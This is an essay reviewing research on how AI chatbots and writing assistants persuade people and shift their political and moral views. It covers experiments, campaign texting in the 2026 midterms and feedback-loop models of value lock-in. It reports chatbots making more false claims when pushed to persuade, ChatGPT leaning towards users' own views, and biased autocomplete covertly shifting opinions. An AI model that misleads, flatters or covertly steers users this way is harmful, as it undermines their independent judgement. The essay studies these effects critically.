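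Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The stakes were very low, since participants were giving away a pound they had just received. Canvassers also normally work face to face. But the result makes it harder to argue that AI changes only what people write on questionnaires.

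### Why many claims persuade people

In the 2025 experiments, researchers tested several explanations for AI's persuasiveness. Giving some models the participants' age, politics and reasons for their opinions added only about 0.4 points, though a common fear is that chatbots will use such information to tailor their arguments to each person. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points.

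Post-training, the training a model receives after its initial training, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. In another test, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so an organisation does not need one of the largest models to persuade people.

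The chatbots' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers told each chatbot to use one of eight strategies, and the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, in which the persuader argues from the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about personal experiences and listens without judging.

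On average, the persuasive effect rose by 0.3 points for each additional factual claim in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 for both human and AI persuaders. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of conversations. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

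This evidence is partly correlational. Nobody varied the number of claims alone, and longer messages differ from shorter ones in other ways. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, and the instruction to provide evidence, the reward model and the speed limit all moved both measures in the same direction.

### Why accuracy falls

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. Accuracy was lower under the conditions that made the chatbots most persuasive. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Each conversation therefore contained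 about twice as many accurate claims, but at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims than when they asked it for real evidence, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, the number of false claims had no clear connection with persuasiveness once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims therefore look like a by-product of making many claims. A plausible explanation is that a model can produce only so many well-supported points about an issue and starts using weaker ones when pressed for more, although the experiments did not test this.

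If that is right, developers may be able to avoid part of the trade-off. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by about 5 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

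Telling a model to be truthful is not enough to prevent one-sided errors. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that the chatbots in the election experiments were unevenly inaccurate despite instructions to stick to the facts, because AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what a model knows. False claims that favour one side more often than the other do more political damage than random mistakes.

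### Moral judgements

Someone who changes his mind about a tax may have learned something about its effects without changing what he cares about. Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring a change in values, though neither shows conclusively whether values changed.

#### Rating immoral acts

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For four of the acts, they then spent five minutes with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

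On average, the ratings the AI tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and those it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4. The control ratings hardly changed. Two weeks later, the averages among the 47 people who returned were 6.8 and 4.7. The immediate changes were about 6 and 16 per cent of the scale's range, similar in size to the effects on political views.

The abstract reports that the effect became stronger over the two weeks. But the changes between the end of the conversation and the follow-up were small enough to be due to chance, and only 26 people contributed to the figures for stricter judgements. The effect sizes, given as Cohen's d (a difference divided by the amount of variation in the data), are also inconsistent. The largest follow-up effect is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text. For the comparison between the persuasive and neutral chatbots, the reported d rises from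 0.181 immediately after the conversation to 0.413 after two weeks. But dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of people, a common way to calculate d for this kind of comparison, gives about 0.49 immediately and 0.31 after two weeks, so by this measure the effect became weaker.

The design is also vulnerable to regression to the mean. Someone who would normally rate an act at 6 but happens to rate it at 8 will probably give a lower rating the next time, even if nobody has argued with her. The chatbot always argued for leniency when the first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so this drift would look like successful persuasion. The drift could also grow over two weeks as people forget their first answers. The control ratings don't rule this out, because they average high and low ratings together, and upward and downward drift could cancel out. Teng and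 colleagues report that an additional analysis excluded regression to the mean. Choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would have been a simpler safeguard.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants remained unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone even when they notice that person is trying to persuade them. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the acts deserved. The results justify a larger study, but they are not evidence that AI can reshape people's basic values in five minutes.

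#### Rules and consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues used larger samples and registered their plans before collecting data. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. The deontological chatbot reasoned from moral rules, such as not harming an innocent person, and the utilitarian chatbot reasoned from what produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again.

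The researchers needed to separate two attitudes, because a person who refuses to harm someone for a good cause may care a great deal about the rule or very little about the benefit. In half of the dilemmas, harming someone produces a better result overall, and in the other half it doesn't. Let B be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the act brings a greater benefit, and N the share she rejects when it doesn't. The standard formulas for her utilitarian inclination U and deontological inclination D are

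U = N − B and D = B / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects 9 of 10 acts that bring no greater benefit and 5 of 10 that do has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. If a chatbot persuades her to accept two more of the acts that bring a greater benefit, U rises to 0.6 and D falls to 0.75.

Each chatbot strengthened its own kind of reasoning and left the other roughly unchanged. After the conversations, the two groups showed large differences in deontological inclination (d = 0.90) and utilitarian inclination (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the first difference had shrunk by about two-fifths, to 0.53, and the second by about a quarter, to 0.73, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The first experiment had no group without a chatbot, and 34 of the 160 recruits did not complete it.

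A second experiment with 274 Americans added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Participants then considered 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on owning firearms. The chatbots had not been told to argue about any of them. The deontological chatbot made people more inclined to follow rules, and people more inclined to follow rules were less willing to vote for all 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing feel less responsible for an existing policy than for a new one.

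If this explanation is correct, an assistant could make people more reluctant to change the law without discussing the law. But the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots, not people's moral inclinations, so the link between those inclinations and policy views is a correlation. For example, a generally cautious person might reject both harmful acts and unfamiliar policies.

In both studies, participants at follow-up judged the same acts or dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot, so they may have remembered their last answer. The policy questions suggest that the effect extended beyond those cases, but participants answered them immediately after the conversations. Nobody has yet tested whether a chatbot's moral reasoning still affects people's judgements of unfamiliar cases weeks later.

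### How much of the effect remains

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | One month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Elections, Lin and colleagues (2025) | More than a month | About a third |
| British policies, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14 per cent |
| Donations, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 4.5 months | None detectable |
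| Moral dilemmas, Lyu and colleagues (2026) | Two weeks | 59 and 74 per cent |
| Immoral acts, Teng and colleagues (2026) | Two weeks | All, but from a small sample |

The election figure comes from a summary of the paper. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also reports that the American effects were weaker after a month but still evident.

The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when 2,782 participants from the comparison with human persuaders rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3 to 26 per cent of the original effect.

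Even the lower figure suggests that the decay slows. If 40 per cent of an effect remained after one month and it kept fading at that rate, only about 1 per cent would remain after five months and 0.01 per cent after ten. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants. Slowing decay is consistent with most people soon returning to their earlier view while a few keep the new one, or with everyone keeping a small part of the change.

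The follow-up also answers a common objection to survey experiments, that participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. They would be unlikely to keep doing this months later, and only for policies they had discussed with an AI. Still, an effect of 2 points is small, and one conversation will rarely decide what someone believes a year later. The experiments do not show whether weekly conversations with the same AI about the same subject would add to the effect or only restore what had faded.

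### Whether facts can manipulate people

If a chatbot gives someone true and relevant facts about a housing policy, and he considers them and finds them convincing, it is not manipulating him, since it neither deceives him nor bypasses his judgement. If he changes his mind about the policy, he may simply have corrected a mistake. In the experiments, facts and evidence worked best at changing people's minds and psychological tricks added little, so a defender of free speech could find the results encouraging.

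In the 2026 experiments, participants were almost no more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned something. A model that repeats an error it cannot recognise may not be deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense. But a campaign that uses an instruction to win votes, knowing it will produce more falsehoods, is deceiving people even if it never writes a false sentence itself. Argyle, a political scientist who also worked on the American study of interactive messages, calls such fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance" in a commentary quoted by Science News.

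Whether a large number of accurate claims bypasses a listener's judgement depends on why it persuades him. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations but can't tell which is right. Each claim may give the listener a further reason, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to him. In both cases he is using his judgement. But he may instead be unable to evaluate 37 claims in 14 minutes and assume that anyone with so much to say must be right. Researchers could test this by adding claims that are true but irrelevant. If these persuade people as well as relevant ones do, people are responding to the number of claims rather than their content.

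True claims can also mislead by what they leave out, as the number of deaths reported after vaccination can. Argyle (2025) writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that people can follow the better argument only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. The chatbots in these experiments argued for one position, like a barrister with no opposing counsel. Human campaigners are selective too, so a one-sided chatbot may still leave someone better informed than the leaflet they would otherwise have read.

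Finally, a chatbot can deceive people about its purpose. The American voters knew that theirs would try to persuade them, while the participants in Hong Kong thought they were just discussing a moral question. A law against manipulation could reasonably require chatbots to disclose that they aim to persuade, and could punish campaigns for knowingly using false claims. Such a law would do little about a chatbot that openly argues for one side with many mostly true claims, which was the most persuasive method in these experiments.

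## Whether these effects reach public opinion

Researchers paid most of the people in these experiments to take part, and nobody argued the other side. For such conversations to change a society's values, four things have to happen. The chatbot has to reach people, they have to engage with it, they must not hear an equally strong case for the opposite view, and they have to keep their new opinion. If there is no rival, the average change across the population is roughly

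effect × share reached × share engaged × share retained.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 provide a figure for engagement. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million text messages in its AI-assisted campaigns. These led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent. Suppose a campaign texts half of all voters about a policy and 1.2 per cent of them reply. Suppose also that the conversation moves those who reply by 9.4 points, the average in the British experiments of 2025, and that 40 per cent of this remains after a month. The average change among all voters is then

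9.4 × 0.5 × 0.012 × 0.4 ≈ 0.02 points.

Low engagement does most of the damage. If everyone who received a text had the conversation, the answer would be 1.9 points.

The estimate could easily be several times too low or too high. Vector may have texted some people more than once, in which case more than 1.2 per cent of the people it texted replied. But people who answer a campaign's texts may already like the candidate, and the chatbots in the election experiments had less effect on people who agreed with them.

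A very small change can still decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Values have no threshold at which a small shift changes the outcome, so a 0.02-point rise in the average person's concern for farm animals would have no effect.

### Campaign chatbots in the midterms

Campaigns usually give the chatbot their own speeches, press releases and website to draw on, so that it doesn't search the open web. Convos.ai, a company that supplies the technology, scores each voter's support from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (would work for the campaign). Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, which led to about 400 conversations (1.7 per cent). He then phoned voters the system had rated as strongly opposed to him. If any of them changed their minds, it would be hard to tell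 whether the chatbot or the phone call had persuaded them.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10 to 20 per cent of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. One woman told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never discussed with anyone. An hour is much longer than the nine minutes people averaged in the British experiments, although an hour of texting may include long pauses. Such long conversations are also rare: if 20 per cent of the 35,000 people who replied stayed that long, 3 million texts led to 7,000 of them.

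Vector trained its chatbots in deep canvassing, a listening technique. It did worse than presenting facts in the British experiments, though those conversations may have been too short for it to work. CBS News doesn't say how many voters changed their minds.

These numbers come from an early stage. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle. If AI handled a billion of them and 1.2 per cent led to a conversation, it would have 12 million conversations. But the reply rate would probably fall as voters received more messages from chatbots.

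### Voters who consulted chatbots themselves

The main obstacle for campaigns is getting people to engage, and someone who asks a chatbot about an election is already willing to. Estimates of how many Americans did this vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about the elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a CITP Blog post by Princeton University researchers, cites another survey that put the figure at 40 per cent and attributes the range to how pollsters ask the question. It adds that 65 per cent of Americans at least sometimes see AI-generated summaries in search engines, which people may not count as using AI.

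In April, 63 per cent of adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), conducted after the vote, only 1 per cent named chatbots as their main source for the results. But people who followed the results elsewhere may still have consulted a chatbot when deciding how to vote.

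If 8 per cent of the population has a conversation as persuasive as those in the British experiments, and 40 per cent of the effect remains, average opinion moves by 0.3 points. If 40 per cent of the population has such a conversation, the shift is 1.5 points. Both figures hold only if everyday chatbots argue for one side as hard as the experimental ones did, and evidence from the midterms suggests that they mostly don't.

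#### What people asked and what they were told

Most political questions to chatbots are factual. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis of two collections of chatbot conversations, in which 5 to 18 per cent of queries were political. Users asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for advice on how to vote.

Just before the election, the Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races to examine the answers ChatGPT gave them. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

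With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small shift. The shift for Republicans was too small to distinguish from chance. Even if that shift is real, this kind of personalisation would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, widening the gap between them without changing the national average much.

The researchers repeated the test with 167 users about a week after the vote (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have*, 2026). When asked whom the user should have voted for, ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether it did so because the election was over or because the question was in the past tense.

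Chatbots recommended candidates far more often in longer conversations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American Study") describes an experiment in which Yale researchers asked about 2,500 weekly chatbot users to talk to one of four chatbots about their state's Senate race. Of these users, who are not representative of voters, 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that all five chatbots its journalists tested refused at first to say whom to vote for, but four gave lists of candidates when the journalists claimed to be in a hurry. An audit based on single questions therefore probably understates how much voting advice people receive.

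This kind of advice can change how people vote without changing their values, by suggesting a means to a goal they already have. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a liberal Democrat asked Claude how she could help stop the Republican in a mayoral race. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent rather than another candidate she was considering.

AI may also make people more confident in what they already think. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, said it speaks positively about whatever he leans towards. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's experience of the world, warned in the same report that users may leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more". A poll that counts only supporters and opponents would not detect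 this, but a more confident public could take longer to correct a value error.

### The case that the fears are overstated

Sceptics point to evidence from real campaigns. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people chose was zero. Most voters already have a party, and the effects of early contact usually fade before election day. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon notes that many people credited the firm Cambridge Analytica with swaying elections in 2016 through messages tailored to individuals, but that later research largely debunked claims about how well this technique worked. He expects AI's impact on elections to be limited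 too.

People also discount messages from sources they distrust, and they may learn to distrust chatbots. In two studies reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), about 3,200 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their attitude or belief. A short warning reduced the model's effect by about 46 per cent.

Another argument is that audiences largely choose their media. A propagandist can produce a million articles overnight, but people have limited attention and mostly give it to sources they know. A new source has to win their trust while its competitors look for mistakes to expose. People who seek out extreme or false material tend to agree with it already, so producing more of it may persuade few new people. Simon doubts that people would talk to persuasive chatbots in the same way if nobody paid them. Roughly 98–99%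 of the campaign texts led to no conversation, which supports his view.

Rival messages also cancel out. CBS News reports that in the American election experiment, chatbots that discussed policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. If the electorate were evenly divided and everyone talked to the other side's chatbot, the average would move by less than 1 point. Campaigns that use equally good AI on equally receptive voters would have no net effect.

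Finally, governments, broadcasters and scientific bodies can usually afford AI systems at least as good as a fringe group's. For example, if a chatbot can persuade someone that vaccines are dangerous, a health service can use another to persuade them otherwise.

### How far the replies succeed

The argument about demand may apply less now that people seek out chatbots. A voter who ignores a campaign's texts may still ask ChatGPT about the candidates. NPR reports that campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat. They can then reach voters through an assistant those voters already use for everyday tasks, without first having to win their attention.

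AI may also make campaigns more effective by helping them find persuadable voters. Kalla and Broockman found an exception to their result when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in identifying voters it could persuade. Scores like those from Convos.ai could make these voters much cheaper to identify. AI may also persuade better than older methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models were more persuasive than actual campaign advertisements, whereas older models were about equal to them. However, this is a low standard because advertisements achieve so little in general elections.

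The claim that rival messages cancel out may apply to opposing campaigns, but no opponent takes part when a user talks to an assistant. In a Pew survey reported by The Next Web, 44 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT and 24 per cent had used Google's Gemini, the next most common. If one of these assistants leaned slightly towards one side of a question, it would push tens of millions of people the same way.

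In the Princeton tests, ChatGPT's answers to a set of news questions leaned towards the Democrats by an average of about 0.9 points both before and after the election. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT is biased, because the judges were themselves AI models and an accurate account of a politician's rally may be unflattering. Switching to a competitor protects users only if the competitors lean in different directions, and models trained on similar text may not.

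People's views on moral questions may be easier to influence than their votes in elections, because fewer people campaign on moral questions. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures, where people can't rely on party labels. The same is true of many moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to keep hens in cages, and parties don't canvass widely on them. People may also have thought less about such questions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

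However, the lack of opposition limits how many people one-sided influence reaches, because people rarely ask about a question nobody is discussing. It may also be temporary, since opponents organise once a moral question threatens to change the law, as they did after Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples. The best opportunity for one-sided influence therefore comes early, when people are first deciding whether there is a problem.

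The argument about established institutions is least reassuring when applied to values. It gives a reason to expect that fringe groups won't win, but when a society's values are wrong, the established view is the one that needs correcting. The promoters of compulsory sterilisation had the Carnegie Institution's money, and if AI had existed then, they could probably have afforded more of it than their opponents.

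The sceptics therefore have a strong case about general elections and unsolicited texts. Their arguments apply less well to an assistant that people choose to consult on a moral question that no one is campaigning about. There is also less evidence for an effect there, because the replies to the sceptics mostly identify ways it could happen.

### What would show an effect on a whole population

Fox News, a conservative television channel, is an earlier example of media influencing voters. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added it in some American towns but not others. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared how the vote changed in the two groups of towns. They estimated that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel was available. People chose whether to watch it, so even a medium that people use voluntarily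 can shift votes.

Researchers could use the same method if a company released a new model in some regions months before others, and the choice of regions was unrelated to their politics. They could also give randomly chosen people a year's access to different assistants and compare their values afterwards. In either case, the survey should come well after the conversations and not mention AI, so that people don't guess its purpose. To show that values had changed, researchers would have to measure moral judgements as well as votes.

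Such a study would have to be very large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups, by the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about

n = 16σ² / δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If σ is 30 points, which is plausible for opinions on a 0 to 100 scale, detecting a shift of 0.3 points takes about 160,000 people in each group. Asking the same people before and after would reduce this considerably, but probably still leave it in the tens of thousands. With 2,000 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.7 points.

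No one appears to have found a population-level effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) called for studies that follow people over time in realistic conditions. In the first studies after the midterms, the Princeton researchers recorded ChatGPT's answers and Pew asked how people had followed the results, but neither measured effects on opinion. In a poll of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, more than half believed they had seen political content made partly with AI, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026). They may have been wrong about what they saw, and the poll did not measure whether the content changed their views. An effect of 0.3 points could have occurred in November without any of these studies detecting it.

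## How values could drift through everyday AI use

Campaigns struggle to get people to talk to their chatbots, but values could also drift through ordinary AI use, without a campaign. A company trains a language model on text written by people and on users' ratings of its answers. Users pick up some of the model's phrases and opinions, which then affect what they write and how they rate later answers. The company trains its next model on this writing and these ratings. If the model leans slightly towards one view, the lean could grow with every round without the company or its users wanting it to.

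Whether this feedback loop shrinks an error or enlarges it depends on how heavily the people and the AI rely on each other.

### When people and AI learn from each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, calculated when the loop enlarges an error. In their model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone takes a new, noisy measurement. Each person also receives the AI's current estimate, and the AI receives every person's. They combine these estimates, giving more weight to the more confident ones. People multiply the AI's reported confidence by a factor λ2, and the AI multiplies each person's by λ1. A factor of 1 means taking the report at face value. λ1 represents how strongly developers train the AI on what people tell it.

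People treat the AI's estimate as fresh evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions. The AI likewise treats people's opinions as independent of what it has told them. The same evidence therefore counts again each time it goes round the loop. The AI takes a fraction λ1 of each person's confidence, adds up the contributions of N − 1 people, and passes the total back to each of them, who accepts a fraction λ2 of it. One trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

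(N − 1)λ1λ2.

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's private estimates and shared beliefs can keep improving, and the group finds the truth. If it is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a steady amount, and the group settles on a wrong value.

Suppose there are 100 people and one AI, so N is 101. If the people and the AI trust each other by a factor of 0.1, the multiplier is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly the threshold. If trust rises to 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and confidence from the earliest measurements grows about 45-fold after 20 trips round the loop. If trust falls to 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and only 1.5 per cent of that confidence is left after 20 trips. When Qiu and colleagues simulated the model with a multiplier of 1.1, all 15 runs ended on a wrong value.

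"Wrong" here means anything other than exactly right, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. With trust of 0.11, the group's final belief would typically miss the truth by only about 3 per cent of the usual error in a single measurement, because it still averages many early measurements by 100 people. The more serious problem is that the group stops learning. About half the weight in its final belief comes from the first seven steps, and later evidence hardly counts. Many past value errors lasted until the public heard from people it had ignored, and a group in this state would hear from them too late to change its mind.

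### How realistic the assumptions are

The people in this model never talk to each other, even though free speech works through discussion. Adding conversations while leaving trust in the AI unchanged can only make lock-in easier, because people then also double-count what they hear from one another. Conversation helps if it reveals the repetition, for example when two friends who took their agreement as a sign that they were right discover that they both asked the same chatbot.

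The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Someone who understood the loop could discount the AI's estimate, but would struggle to know by how much. Her own opinions are a tiny part of what the AI has learned, so she would need to know how much it had already influenced everyone else. Developers are better placed to find out, but Qiu and colleagues point out that current training methods treat human feedback as something the AI cannot influence.

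The most important assumption is that trust stays the same as the group grows. With 100 million users, trust of only 0.0001 in each direction would reach the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people don't behave like this, since a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' confidence rather than adding it up, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1), the number of users would cancel out, and lock-in would require λ2 to be greater than 1. People would have to trust the AI's estimates more than their own. Some people may do so on some subjects, but this is a far stronger condition than trust of 0.11.

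Finally, everyone in the model keeps measuring a quantity that has a correct value. Qiu and colleagues think a similar process could entrench harmful beliefs where there is no objective truth, and give slavery and racism as examples. They also mention opposing forces, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data. These forces are probably weaker for values, because an AI can check a mathematical proof without relying on anyone's opinion but can't check a moral claim that way.

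### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to test whether the loop also works with opinions expressed in ordinary language. They gave these agents opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will be good for young people. In each round, another copy of the model read all the opinions and summarized them. The researchers told the agents that this copy was an expert and how much to trust it, and each agent then revised its opinion.

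A larger model scored the opinions from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 as opposite extremes. On all four questions, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. One question was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Supreme Court justice, had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring when her cancer returned. On that question, the agents' average score rose from near 0.5 to near 0.9 over 200 rounds.

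It is odd that the opinions went to an extreme, because an expert that simply averaged them would have kept them near the middle. The model probably has its own tendency when it summarises or revises opinions, and all 100 copies would share it. Real people differ more and encounter new evidence, which Qiu and colleagues want to include in future simulations. So the simulation shows that such a loop can eliminate disagreement among copies of one model, but we can learn little from it about how fast this would happen among people.

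For evidence about people, they used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. It contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year, mostly with now-obsolete versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers used a language model to extract the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader categories nearer the root. They then selected the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

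Their main measure of diversity compares pairs of concepts. For each pair, they found the smallest branch that contains both. If the whole tree has T concepts and the branch has B, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

Diversity ranges from 0, when the concepts are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. In a tree of a million concepts, an average T/B of 1,000 gives a diversity of 0.5.

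Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people learn to use a versatile tool for more purposes. People may also have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains the opposite trends in value-related concepts.

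The researchers also looked at what happened when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend at the time of a switch is a hint that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the diversity of value-related concepts turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. The other measures mostly showed the same pattern, though the variety of topics turned upwards after one switch. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for differences between them, all six measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

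Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't yet know why diversity dropped. A more basic problem is that they measured the subjects people raised, not the opinions they held. Someone who wants to ban abortion and someone who wants to legalise it may both write about abortion, and so look alike. A fall in diversity could mean users agreed more, or only that more of them asked about the same subjects. The researchers propose a better test, in which a browser extension alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

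### Writing with a biased assistant

Randomised experiments with writing assistants have tested one half of the loop, the influence of AI on its users. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions they expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

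*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a larger study by several of the same researchers, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and they could press tab to accept a suggestion. A control group wrote without help, and another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

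People with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, similar to the effect of a chatbot that argues openly for one side. About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their views shifted too. The list of arguments had less effect, so information alone doesn't explain the result. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer what they think from their own words. The suggestions may also make some arguments come to mind more easily. The researchers could not tell which explanation is right.

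#### Warnings did not help

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's views weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned left or right depending on the topic. The views of people who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's did not.

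Telling participants that the assistant was biased, whether before or afterwards, did not reduce how much they shifted. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions found them "reasonable and balanced".

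This is surprising, because a short warning nearly halved the effect of chatbots that tried to persuade people in conversation. Perhaps people can argue with a chatbot once they know its purpose, but find it harder to argue with a sentence that appears in their own essay. Nobody has tested this explanation. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, told Dolan that warnings may have to appear alongside the suggestions to work.

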